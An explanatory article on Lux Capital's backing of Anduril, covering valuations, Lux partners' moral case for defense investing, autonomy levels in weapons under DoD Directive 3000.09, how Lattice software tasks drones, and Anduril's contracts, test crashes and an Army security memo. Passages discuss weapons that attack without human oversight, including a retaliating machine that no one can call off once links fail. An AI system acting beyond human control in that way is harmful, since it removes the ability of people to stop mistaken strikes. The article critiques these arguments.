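# Lux Capital, Anduril and the debate over autonomous weapons

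## How Lux Capital came to back Anduril, and what the stake became worth

Lux Capital is a New York venture capital firm that invests in young science and technology companies. It backed Anduril Industries, a California company that makes drones, missiles and surveillance towers, along with Lattice, the software that combines their sensor data and directs them. When Anduril started in 2017, most venture investors avoided weapons. In October 2026, its employees could sell their shares at a price that valued the company at about $90 billion. Lux's partners describe the investment as a moral duty as well as a good bet. Critics object to autonomous weapons and to venture capital's role in building them.

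Josh Wolfe, Peter Hébert and Robert Paull founded Lux in 2000, with Bill Conway, a co-founder of the private equity firm Carlyle, as their first outside investor. Lux was a modest firm for most of its history. It raised a $350 million fund in 2015 and closed its ninth and largest, at $1.5 billion, in January 2026. It now manages about $7 billion.

The best known of Anduril's five founders is Palmer Luckey, who had earlier founded the virtual-reality company Oculus. The others are Brian Schimpf, the chief executive; Matt Grimm; Joe Chen; and Trae Stephens, a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund. Their first product was a network of sentry towers for the border with Mexico. Marinova (2019) reported in *Secretive Defense Tech Startup Anduril Reaches Unicorn Status* that the system could detect motion within two miles and helped customs agents catch 55 people during a ten-week trial.

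### How a venture fund works

A venture capital fund pools outside investors' money to buy stakes in young companies. These investors, called limited partners, are mostly endowments, pension funds and other institutions, and they typically commit their money for about ten years. The firm that runs the fund charges an annual fee, often around 2%, and keeps a share of any profit, often 20%. Limited partners receive cash only when a company goes public, another company buys it, or the fund sells its stake to a private buyer.

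Most young companies fail or return little, so a venture fund depends on a few very large successes. Suppose a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies and aims to triple its money. If ten fail outright and seven return their $5 million, the fund has $35 million back. The remaining three must then bring in $265 million, nearly 18 times what the fund paid for them. Because the fund can lose at most $5 million on any one company but has no limit on what it can gain, a venture investor can sensibly prefer a company with a small chance of becoming enormous to one that will probably do fairly well.

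Lux can write early checks of around $100,000 and late ones of $150 million to $200 million, according to TBPN Digest's *Josh Wolfe on Lux Capital's $1.5B fund, the bifurcation of venture* (2026), a summary of an interview. Wolfe named Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles, as one of the few companies generating cash among the 350 to 400 that Lux has backed over two decades. Aerospace and defense now make up about a third of the firm's activity.

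Most funds avoided Anduril in 2017. Asplund, in *The biggest mistake defense startups make*, recalls that venture investors saw it as "uninvestable" and that its border work put off software engineers. Schimpf has also said that defense drew little venture money then, in a statement included in *Anduril Raises $5 Billion Series H at $61 Billion Valuation* (2026), a notice from Anduril's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer. This lack of interest can attract a fund that needs outliers, because fewer rivals bid up the price.

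### What the documents show about Lux's entry

Lux had invested in Anduril by July 2020 at the latest, when Anduril raised $200 million at a valuation of about $1.9 billion. Andreessen Horowitz, a large Californian venture firm, led the round, and Fortune (2020) listed Lux among seven investors that joined the round.

The evidence for 2017 is thinner, and most of it comes from Lux. In Lux Capital's *A Serious Investment in a Serious Company*, an undated post, Wolfe wrote that the firm had invested "from the very first round" and "very substantially" in the latest one, probably the July 2020 round. He gave a fuller account in a 2025 interview, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Josh Wolfe on defense tech bubble risks, sail drone's pivot to gray* (2025). According to that summary, his only research was a conversation at Balthazar, a New York restaurant, where one of the founders said he was starting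 a company with Luckey and Wolfe said he was in. Wolfe called it Lux's first pure defense bet, after earlier investments in satellites and in software for the intelligence agencies.

Investor lists from the time do not include Lux. Marinova's article of September 2019 said Anduril had raised about $58.5 million and named seven backers, among them Founders Fund, XYZ Ventures and General Catalyst. That total closely matches the first two funding rounds recorded in *Anduril Stock*, by the trading platform Nasdaq Private Market. These were a seed round (the first sale of shares to outside investors) of $17 million in July 2017 and a second round of $41 million in September 2018. Marinova's list therefore covers the period in which Lux says it first invested. But she introduced the names with "including", and such lists often leave out small holders.

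The first check may have come from Wolfe himself, which would explain Lux's absence from the 2019 list. Ithildin's *Lux Capital*, an anonymous online dossier, states that he put personal money into the seed round. This would also fit Margaux MacColl's January 2023 profile of Wolfe in The Information, which says he "battled his own firm's partners" to invest in Anduril, since he might have used his own money if they refused. Still, Ithildin cites no source for the claim, and Wolfe uses "we" throughout his post. The fight with his partners may also have been about a later, larger check.

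The evidence for the seed investment is therefore Lux's own statement. The claim is credible because Wolfe made it publicly, and Anduril's founders and other backers could have corrected him. The size of the check and whose money it was remain unknown. It cannot have been large by Lux's present standards, because several firms shared a round of $17 million. Founders Fund led the round. Lux's website describes the firm as "the first investor" in a group of companies that includes Anduril, but the record only supports calling it one of the first. Asplund credits the first check to Ross Fubini of XYZ, and *The Story of Anduril* (2025), published by General Catalyst, dates General Catalyst's own investment to the seed round as well.

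Wolfe's ties to the military deepened after 2017. According to MacColl, Wolfe watched American soldiers train during a two-week tour of Southeast Asia and Japan in 2019. He then went to the Pentagon and told General Tony Thomas, the head of US Special Operations Command, that the troops' equipment was badly out of date. Thomas retired from the army and joined Lux as a venture partner in 2020.

Wolfe also sent Anduril a start-up that had come to Lux for money, Dive Technologies, a maker of underwater drones. He says Lux backs only one company in each category, and it already owned part of Saildrone, which makes sea drones. By his account, Anduril won an Australian contract for underwater vehicles two to three months after the referral. He also thinks that if Anduril is worth $50 billion or more, it can afford to buy start-ups for $1 billion each, which gives the venture funds that backed them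 a way to cash out.

### Anduril's valuations

The table combines Nasdaq Private Market's figures for the amounts raised with valuations from press reports and Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

| Date | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 (seed) | $17 million | not public |
| September 2018 | $41 million | not public |
| Late 2019 | $120 million | over $1 billion |
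| July 2020 | $200 million | about $1.9 billion |
| June 2021 | $450 million | about $4.7 billion |
| 2022 | $1.48 billion | $8.5 billion |
| August 2024 | $1.5 billion | $14 billion |
| June 2025 | $2.5 billion | $30.5 billion |
| May 2026 | $5 billion | $61 billion |
| October 2026 (employee share sale) | no new money | about $90 billion |

On May 13, 2026, Anduril announced the funding round that valued it at $61 billion (Washington Technology, *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round*, 2026). Some accounts date that valuation to March, when Ludlow (2026), in *Thrive Capital, Andreessen to Lead $4 Billion Anduril Round*, reported a plan to raise money at about $60 billion.

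In July, Jeans and Wang (2026), in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*, reported a still higher figure, citing two people familiar with the discussions. Anduril said it had decided nothing, and there is no sign that the round had closed by mid-October. The company then opened a sale in which current and former staff could sell up to $1.3 billion of shares at $94.80 each. Dina (2026), in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*, and Ramesh (2026), in *Anduril sets $90 billion valuation in employee share sale*, both compared that price with the May round and mentioned no round in between.

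Lux has not published the size of its holding, so any estimate of its gain is only an illustration. Anduril's valuation rose from $1.9 billion in July 2020 to $61 billion in May 2026, a factor of 32. An early holder gains less than that, because each round creates new shares and leaves existing holders with a smaller part of the company. If each of the five rounds after July 2020 diluted them by 10%, they would keep 0.9⁵, or 59%, of their original percentage, and their stake would be worth about 19 times as much (32 × 0.59). An investment of $10 million in July 2020 would then have become about $190 million by May 2026. The rounds in the table imply dilution of between 8% and 17% each, which lowers the multiple slightly, to about 18.

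Even that may be too high, since companies also issue shares to employees and to the owners of businesses they buy. Share prices reflect this dilution. Premier Alts' *Funding History*, a broker's page, puts the price in June 2025 at $40.88. Between then and October 2026, Anduril's valuation nearly tripled, but its share price rose only 2.3-fold, which was the gain for an investor who held shares throughout.

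Lux's gain is still on paper. The October sale was for employees, not venture funds. Schimpf said in July that Anduril was in no hurry to go public, although Luckey has said it eventually will. Until then, Lux can cash out only by selling its stake to a private buyer.

A valuation of this kind is also limited evidence of what the company is worth, because it applies the price a few buyers agreed to pay for a small part of the company to all the shares. The investors of May 2026 bought about 8% of Anduril, and they paid mostly for expected growth. The company's revenue in 2025 was $2.2 billion, so $61 billion was about 28 times a year's sales and $90 billion is about 41 times. Lockheed Martin is one of the primes, the few large contractors that hold most big US weapons contracts. Jeans and Wang put its market value at $130 billion, which is less than twice its annual sales.

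The gap reflects a belief that Anduril will grow very fast and take work from the primes. It is weak evidence of whether the weapons work. Buyers may have seen test results that the public has not, but a company can win large orders before its products have succeeded in combat. The July talks included the idea of a second round at a higher price, which might have depended on Anduril meeting certain financial targets.

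In the 2025 interview, Wolfe called a defense-technology bubble inevitable and blamed the way money reaches the sector. Universities and hospitals that refuse on ethical grounds to invest in weapons will put money into a fund that invests in other funds, some of which back defense companies. He expects too much capital to chase too few credible companies, followed by fraud and crashes.

### Degrees of autonomy in weapons

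Much of what investors are paying for is autonomy, and much of the dispute about Anduril concerns how far that autonomy should extend to the decision to attack. The degree of human control is usually described in terms of a loop, which consists of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system attacks and nobody can intervene. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person, so the term covers the last two arrangements.

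These labels describe ways of operating, and the same drone may be capable of all three. They also don't measure the quality of the supervision. A person still counts as "in the loop" with only two seconds to approve a target, or as "on the loop" while watching fifty drones at once.

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes systems that an operator supervises and can halt. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Homing missiles that steer themselves after launch usually count as semi-autonomous.

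The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could meet that standard by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon, without approving each strike. The directive does not require a human in the loop, although people often say it does. It also calls for a legal review and realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended must break off or ask an operator for instructions.

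Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. At each stage, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the review. Exempt systems include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defenses that protect bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attack, where incoming missiles may leave no time for a person to approve each shot. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. These rules are internal policy, so the Pentagon can change them without a vote in Congress, but a law passed in December 2023 requires it to notify the congressional defense committees when it does.

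## What Lux's partners say in defense of funding military AI

Lux's partners have publicly defended their military investments for years. They discussed autonomous weapons in most depth in Invest Like the Best's *The Past, Present, and Future of Defense*, a March 2021 podcast interview with Wolfe and Thomas, the retired general. Lux Capital's *Meet the people behind lux* still lists Thomas as a venture partner. In his long interviews of 2025, Wolfe talked mostly about China, contracts and the failings of the prime contractors, and hardly at all about when a machine should be free to attack.

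### The duty to take part

In January 2023, Wolfe complained to The Information of a "generational indifference" to the military-industrial complex, mixed with disdain, and called it "an immoral stance". He believes that hostile states will put AI into their weapons whatever American investors do, and that democracies will be less able to defend themselves if they fall behind. He concludes that people who could help prevent this and choose not to are partly to blame.

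Wolfe's main example is China, which requires private companies to share useful technology with its armed forces under a policy called military-civil fusion. In ChinaTalk's *Josh Wolfe on Elon and the Tech Right, R&D, and Parenting*, he said Americans had turned against the military-industrial complex just as China was making this cooperation compulsory. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, reasons similarly. The Republic reported in 2026 that he came to see Anthropic's limits on the use of its AI model Claude as an irrational obstacle, because rivals like China could give their own weapons more autonomy.

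But an investor or company can help the military without agreeing to build everything it wants. Anthropic entered a $100 million Pentagon competition in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*. It proposed using Claude to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a drone swarm. Claude would have no part in choosing targets, and people would be able to shut the system down. Anthropic did not win the competition. It holds that current models are too unreliable to run weapons without human oversight. China's plans are a reason to take defense seriously, but they don't determine how much autonomy American weapons should have.

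It is also unclear how much one company's refusal matters. In Newcomer's *Josh Wolfe on America's Next War and Why It Isn't Taiwan* (2025), Wolfe recalled Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. Google gave up its part in 2018 after employees protested, and Wolfe said other companies, including Lux's own Clarifai, came in and won the contracts, though Clarifai had been working on Maven since 2017. Wolfe would say that refusing does not stop a program if someone else always takes the contract. But in that case refusing also does little harm, so it is hard to call it immoral on the ground that it leaves the country undefended.

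Wolfe's reproach carried more weight when money was scarce. The Information put venture investment in aerospace and defense technology at an average of $6.7 billion a year over 2021 and 2022. Fortune (2026) reported that venture firms invested a record $19.8 billion in defense technology in the first quarter of 2026 alone. One more willing fund could decide whether a company like Anduril survived in 2017, but is much less likely to do so now.

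### Building it first

A related argument in the 2021 interview is that the United States should build the technology before China does, because whoever builds a technology first shapes the rules for its use and the United States would write better ones. Wolfe has since said that the United States is losing in 37 of 44 key technologies. That figure matches a 2023 count by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which compared countries by their highly cited research papers. The count did not measure weapons, although a lead in papers may become a lead in weapons.

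Wolfe doesn't think technology favors freedom by itself. He told his host, Eric Newcomer, that Hitler and Mussolini had taken over radio, which people had expected to be liberating, and he described how China tracks visitors from the moment they land. He said America is different because its Constitution protects individuals from the state. Newcomer asked about Chris Krebs, a former US cybersecurity official who had criticized President Trump and said he had just lost his fast-track border clearance. Wolfe did not know the case, but he agreed that people were right to fear demands for loyalty and the use of technology to enforce them. The leadership argument therefore depends on how future American governments behave, and investors have little control over that once the weapons exist.

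The atomic bomb is the obvious historical test. Wolfe told ChinaTalk that the world was better off because America built it before Germany, and few people would disagree. But being first gave the United States only limited power to set the rules for nuclear weapons. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949, and by 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, five countries had tested one. Fear of a rival can also outlast the evidence for it. Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and the American project continued.

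Armed drones are a closer comparison. The United States led the field after 2001 and restricted exports. China then sold armed drones to countries the United States had turned down, including Jordan and the United Arab Emirates.

### Precision and the number of strikes

The 2021 interview also includes the argument that funding better sensors and guidance should save lives, because more accurate weapons kill fewer bystanders. Commanders will attack important targets with whatever weapons they have, and a small missile that lands within a few feet of its target kills fewer people nearby than a large bomb that lands across the street.

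Precision only helps if the target is the right one. Drone strikes in the war on terror often killed the wrong people, as The Markup points out. In August 2021, five months after the interview, an American drone crew in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, mistook its driver for an Islamic State bomber and fired a missile at the car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The missile hit where the crew aimed it, killing him and nine other people, seven of them children. AI might reduce such errors, or it might make them faster. Finding out would require measuring how often a system identifies people correctly, rather than how close its missiles land.

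Precision may also make strikes more frequent, because a commander who would refuse a strike likely to kill two bystanders might approve one likely to kill one. Suppose an air force carries out 10 strikes that kill two bystanders each, then buys a weapon that halves the deaths per strike and uses it 30 times. Total bystander deaths rise from 20 to 30. Halving the deaths per strike saves lives only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

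A defender of the argument could reply that some of the extra strikes would replace ground assaults or heavier bombing that would have killed more people. That is probably true in some wars, but it depends on how commanders use the weapon, so accuracy figures can't show whether it is.

### Thomas on crews, retaliation and doubt

Thomas argued in the 2021 interview for removing crews from military vehicles by default. A commander can send an uncrewed aircraft on a mission too dangerous for a pilot, and there is no crew to rescue if it goes down. The worry is again that leaders may use force more often when none of their own people can die.

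A vehicle without a crew isn't necessarily autonomous. Two people on the ground fly a Predator drone, for example. But they need a radio link, which a capable enemy will try to jam. A drone that loses its link can turn back, circle or carry on by itself. Removing crews therefore creates pressure for autonomy, even if nobody set out to build an autonomous weapon.

Thomas also argued for a machine that could retaliate after communications fail. The aim is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or bring unacceptable losses. An enemy who could win by cutting commanders off from their weapons has a reason to strike first, but that reason largely disappears if the weapons would retaliate anyway.

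The danger is that the machine might act on a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report false. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. Nobody could step in like this with the kind of machine Thomas described, because the link needed to call it off would already have failed. By contrast, the Pentagon directive in force in 2021 barred semi-autonomous weapons carried by uncrewed vehicles from choosing new targets if they lost contact. Thomas's machine would have counted as an autonomous weapon and needed approval from senior officials.

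In the same interview, Thomas said he had felt doubt when ordering strikes, and he thought commanders should never lose it. Wolfe praised the lawyers who oversee drone operators. Both safeguards suit a remotely flown drone, which can circle for hours while people argue about what the video shows. They would work poorly for the retaliating machine, because a commander could feel doubt when deciding whether to switch it on but would not yet know what it was going to attack.

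It is reasonable to want human doubt in ordinary strikes and automatic retaliation in one extreme case. But someone would have to define that case in advance, including how long the silence must last and what else must have happened, and then trust sensors to recognize it. Ordinary strikes may also speed up until no lawyer could review each one. Lux Capital's *Defense Fordism and AI*, a post apparently written just before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, said that "full autonomous war is just around the corner" and predicted that the war in Ukraine might be one of the last that human perception could keep up with.

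### Drones and the defense of Taiwan

Wolfe's account of deterrence centers on China. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, wants to be able to turn the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" of thousands of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft to delay a Chinese invasion until other forces arrive. The theory is that China won't invade if it expects to fail. Wolfe told Newcomer that he applauded the plan and that "we stand to benefit" as drones from Anduril, Saildrone and others help block Chinese ships. By "we" he may have meant the United States or Lux, which owns part of both companies.

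In the same answer, however, he said he did not expect an invasion, because China doesn't need one. He thinks China will take Taiwan by other means, perhaps by staging an attack on a mainlander in Taipei and sending in a "peacekeeping" force over a weekend. Swarms of drones in the strait would do little to stop that. He also suggested that China builds ships partly to draw the United States into a ruinous arms race, much as America did to the Soviet Union. Cheap drones are a sensible answer to that strategy if they stay cheap, although China can build them in large numbers too.

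### Startups against the primes

Lux's partners argue that startups build weapons faster and more cheaply than the big defense contractors, so money put into startups buys more security. In 1993 the Pentagon told the heads of those contractors, at a dinner now known as the Last Supper, that budgets would shrink and many of their companies would not survive. The companies then merged into a handful. Wolfe told Newcomer that the survivors were "fat and lazy". His example was the F-35 fighter, which is late, over budget and made in more than 350 congressional districts.

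Incentives explain much of the difference. Under a traditional cost-plus contract, the government pays a contractor's development costs and adds a fee, so a delay costs the contractor little. Wolfe explained in Calcalist's *Despite disgusting descriptions of the IDF, the world still wants Israeli tech* that Anduril used its investors' money to build a finished product before showing it to the military. A company that works this way loses money by being slow. Its investors bear the loss if the product fails, but they expect to be repaid many times over if it succeeds. Once the armed forces depend on a startup's product, the startup has the same reasons to raise its prices as any prime contractor.

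By 2026 Wolfe had figures from the Iran war to support his case. According to Lux Capital's *Lux Q1 2026 Report* (2026), Lockheed Martin makes about 600 PAC-3 interceptor missiles a year, while Iran makes 10,000 Shahed attack drones a month for less than $40,000 each. A PAC-3 costs about $4 million, so firing one at a Shahed costs the defender at least 100 times what the drone cost the attacker. The report also says the United States fired 170 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the first 100 hours of the war, three times what the Pentagon had requested for the whole year.

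These numbers are strong evidence for cheaper weapons but weaker evidence against the primes. If 170 Tomahawks was three times the annual request, the Pentagon had asked for fewer than 60, and no sensible company builds hundreds of missiles that its only large customer has not ordered. Startups will have the same customer. It is also unclear whether they were ready for this war. AllMind AI's *The Iran war is defense tech's chance to shine*, an aggregator's summary of a news report, says that few of the new systems were available when the fighting began. It puts defense-technology deals at $49.9 billion in 2025, compared with $4.7 billion in the 2026 budget for low-cost drones and defenses against them.

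Wolfe also told the story of the Predator's origin in the 2021 interview. The historical record partly supports his argument. Abraham Karem, an engineer who had designed aircraft in Israel, built a forerunner in his Los Angeles garage around 1981. It could stay in the air far longer than the military's own drones. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid him to develop a larger version, but the armed services lost interest and Karem's company went bankrupt. General Atomics, an established private company, bought what was left, kept Karem's team and flew the first Predator in 1994. A tiny company did have the better idea, as Wolfe's argument would predict, but the government paid to develop it, and the company failed before it found a customer.

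### The bubble Wolfe expects

That wait could put many of today's startups out of business too. The bubble that Wolfe predicted in May 2025 depends on institutions that pay for weapons only through other funds. According to the summary in TBPN Digest, this indirectness makes them invest more freely. An endowment that invests this way is still in the arms business, and it has given up any say in which weapons it pays for.

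Prices since then fit the prediction. Fortune reported in July 2026 that young defense companies were raising money at 17 to 50 times their revenue, and sometimes more. This suggests that investors have a lot of money to put into few companies, though it does not show that the money came by the route Wolfe described. Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens also expects many companies to fail (Lazarus, 2026, *Anduril's Trae Stephens says defense tech is headed for a shakeout*). In a June video interview with Fortune, *How this multi-millionaire investor spots billion-dollar ideas* (2026), Wolfe was still discussing where the bubble would break.

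He sounded more optimistic with Calcalist, apparently also in the spring of 2025. Asked whether defense was a short-lived wartime bubble, he said this time was different, and that investors would lose money on weaker companies while the best ones lasted. The two statements are compatible, since railways and the internet both survived after their bubbles burst. But he gave the more reassuring answer in an interview where he also said Lux had put over $1 billion into defense technology and raised another $200 million for it.

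### How far to trust an interested party

Lux earns more if other people accept these arguments, because a fund that backs a risky young company needs later investors to put in more money. Eric Newcomer suggested on his podcast that gatherings of defense investors serve partly to assure everyone that this money will come. The moral case helps to raise that money. Wolfe told Calcalist that some of Lux's limited partners see defense as meaningful in the way cancer research is, and that the goal is to reduce human suffering. iConnections advertised a session with Wolfe, for people who manage institutions' money, on both the "moral calculus" of investing in the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to destroying it) and the reasons early bets on Anduril paid off. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objects to this kind of "virtuous" message from venture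 capitalists in general. In a Carnegie Council interview that introduces her argument without naming Lux, she links the message to an industry that relies on constant conflict to test and improve its weapons.

Wolfe's interest in the outcome does not make his arguments wrong. Anyone can check his reasoning about deterrence or precision without trusting him, but his factual claims need outside support. He is most believable when he says something inconvenient, such as that he doesn't expect the invasion that Lux's drones are meant to deter. His bubble warning is a less clear case, because such a warning can steer investors toward a big, established firm. By January 2026 he was predicting that 90% of small, undistinguished venture funds would disappear, according to TBPN Digest, just as Lux closed its largest fund.

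Thomas's account of his doubts is good evidence of how one commander experienced the decision to kill, because he gave those orders himself, before he had any stake in Lux. Evidence on whether Anduril's weapons work, and whether they cost less than the prime contractors' weapons, has to come from test results, combat records and contract prices.

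## What contracts, tests and combat show about Anduril's systems

Nearly everything Anduril makes connects to its Lattice software, so the company's record depends on Lattice as much as on its aircraft and boats. Anduril wants other firms to connect their own sensors and robots to Lattice, and it publishes technical guides for them. Outsiders can use these guides to follow most of the steps between detecting an object and acting on it.

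### How Lattice works

Lattice keeps a shared map of whatever its sensors and machines report. Anduril's *Entities overview* divides most of the items on the map into assets and tracks. An asset is something an operator controls, such as a radar or a drone. A track is something a sensor has detected but friendly forces don't control, such as a vehicle, a person or a bird.

Suppose a small drone flies toward a base that uses Lattice. A radar detects it and publishes a track with its position. A camera on a tower detects something in the same part of the sky and publishes another track. Lattice's fusion engine compares the two and links them if they seem to come from the same object, so the operator sees one drone instead of two. Lattice deletes each track at a set expiry time unless new data extends that time.

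The track then needs a type, such as "bird", "possible person" or one of the military's five size groups for drones, and a disposition, which can be friendly, neutral, suspicious or hostile. No person has to act up to this point. According to Anduril's *Publish entities to Lattice*, the asset usually assigns the disposition itself, and may change it from suspicious to hostile as more information comes in. Anduril's *Principles* says the company's first sentry towers sorted suspected threats "independent of a human operator".

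The response begins with a task, which is an instruction to a machine, a group of machines or a person. In this example, the operator might first send a drone to look at the intruder and then order an interceptor to ram it. According to Anduril's *Tasks overview*, Lattice passes on the task, the machine reports its progress, and the task ends in success or failure. Lattice sends a machine only the kinds of task listed in that machine's catalog. An operator can ask to cancel a task, according to Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks*, but a cancellation can't reach a drone that has lost its radio link.

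Anduril's *CreateTask* lets either a human user or a software service create a task. A customer could therefore require an operator to order every interception, which would keep a human in the loop, or let software send the interceptor while an operator watches. According to a company profile on Built In, Lattice lets one operator run many machines and breaks that person's intent into tasks. A single human order may thus produce many instructions that nobody reads individually.

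The public guides don't specify how much approval an attack needs. Their examples are tasks such as identifying an object by sight, and developers have to ask Anduril for the list of tasks that applies to their project. In a July 2026 naval exercise, a seabed sonar detected an underwater drone and Lattice passed the track to an operator, who could then act against it, according to Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), a press release.

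Air defense may leave people less to do. In November 2025 Anduril announced that the US Army had picked Lattice for its counter-drone work. Janes quoted the company's promise of "automated fire-control capabilities" and a faster sequence "from detection to defeat". A critic in the Columbus Free Press argues that human approval in such a system could become a "procedural checkbox". That could happen, but automated fire control can also mean that a computer works out where to aim and a person decides whether to shoot.

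### What governments have bought

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft program is the US Air Force's plan for uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build the first of them (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). Anduril's jet is the YFQ-44A, or Fury.

The Air Force buys the autonomy software separately, and six other companies are competing to supply it. This lets the Air Force change the software without replacing the aircraft and makes it less dependent on either manufacturer. The award therefore shows only that the Air Force wants Anduril's airframe, since another company may write the software that controls how Fury behaves in combat.

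Fury first flew in October 2025. Losey (2025), in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*, described the flight as semiautonomous, an approach Anduril had argued would let it "leapfrog" parts of the usual testing. By September 2026 Fury had flown beside F-35 fighters, but Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, reported that Anduril was still working toward demonstrating real teamwork between the two. According to D'Urso (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury Expands Its Weapons Options With Air-to-Ground Munitions*, Anduril had also checked that several air-to-ground weapons fit the jet. A fit check doesn't test whether the aircraft can find and hit a target.

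Anduril's largest known Australian order is for Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine. Australia agreed in September 2025 to pay A$1.7 billion (US$1.12 billion) for a fleet, and Microwave Journal reported that production had already begun. A 2024 Breaking Defense headline described the project as "one year early and on budget". That schedule is some of the best evidence for the claim by Lux's partners that startups build faster, but Australia has not published results showing what the submarine can do on a mission.

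The largest American figure comes from Built In's *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* (2026), which mentions a US military deal that "could reach $20 billion". The page *lattice c2* on mikersays, a personal wiki, dates the deal to March 2026 and describes it as an Army contract with fixed prices and no fixed quantity. Under such a contract the Army places orders as it needs them, so $20 billion is a ceiling and the Army could spend much less. That ceiling is about nine times Anduril's 2025 revenue.

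A smaller agreement is more useful for judging the software. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril $100 million and 11 months to build a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system for running a division. Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* lists six partners, including Palantir and Microsoft. The Marine Corps has also given Anduril a five-year, $200 million contract for a counter-drone system.

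Contracts are good evidence of demand but weaker evidence of performance, because armed forces also buy out of urgency or to keep several suppliers in business. General Atomics won its June contract after its own prototype crashed in April. Its president attributed the crash to an autopilot fault, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. In November 2025 the Pentagon announced an order for up to $50 million of Anduril's Altius drones on the same day as an Air Force demonstration of the drone. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests that month.

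### Accidents on the test range

The Reuters report appeared a day after The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), and most of what the public knows about Anduril's failures comes from these two articles. *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site* (Popa, 2026) describes a later accident. The table covers the cases in which something crashed, broke or exploded.

| Date | System | What happened | Reported by | Cause made public |
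|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | One Ghost X, a small reconnaissance helicopter | Spun out of control and crashed near soldiers in Germany | Reuters | Rotor fault |
| August 2025 | One Fury prototype | Engine damage in a ground test | The Wall Street Journal | A nail |
| August 2025 | One counter-drone interceptor | Crashed and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon | The Wall Street Journal | None |
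| November 2025 | Two Altius drones | One fell 8,000 feet, the other spiraled down | Reuters | None |
| June 2026 | One solid rocket motor | Exploded on a test stand, with no injuries | Popa | None |

The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* defends the company. Anduril said it had fixed the Ghost X rotor fault and called the rocket explosion routine, although insiders said the schedule was slipping. The company described the failures in the Reuters report as "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests.

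The Ghost X, Fury and rocket-motor failures look mechanical and provide little evidence about autonomy. The Altius crashes are harder to classify, because a drone can crash because of a broken wing or a mistake in its flight software. Anduril's published reply discussed an Altius trial, but the problem it described, as summarized by Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, was a software fault that made a launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers fixed it and the drone flew two days later. That fault doesn't explain why two other drones crashed.

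### The drone boats

The clearest failure of Lattice itself happened off California in May 2025, when the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on it. More than a dozen rejected their instructions and idled in the water, creating a hazard for other vessels. Crews towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning, according to the Journal's article, as excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*.

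Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril said a software fault had stopped the boats and that it fixed the fault before testing resumed.

When a machine can't process an instruction, idling is much safer than carrying on at speed. But this failure affected a large part of the fleet at once. A fault in shared software can disable many boats, unlike a broken engine, which is a serious weakness in a plan to deter China with swarms.

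Anduril's competitors Saronic and BlackSea Technologies have had similar trouble. In another Navy test off California in the summer of 2025, one of their drone boats stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported, based on videos of the crash.

### The Army's security memo

Lattice also had trouble in the NGC2 prototype. A September 5, 2025 memo signed by Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance". Stone (2025) reported that the memo recommended treating the system as a "very high risk". Security flaws in a command system can be as dangerous as bad flying, because an intruder could read a division's plans or feed it false information.

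Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version. Luckey said in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time since July* (2025) that the company had simply turned on existing Lattice features that the first prototype lacked, and he accused the leakers of bad faith. The Army backed Anduril's main point with a statement that it had reduced the risks, which Pomerleau reported in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

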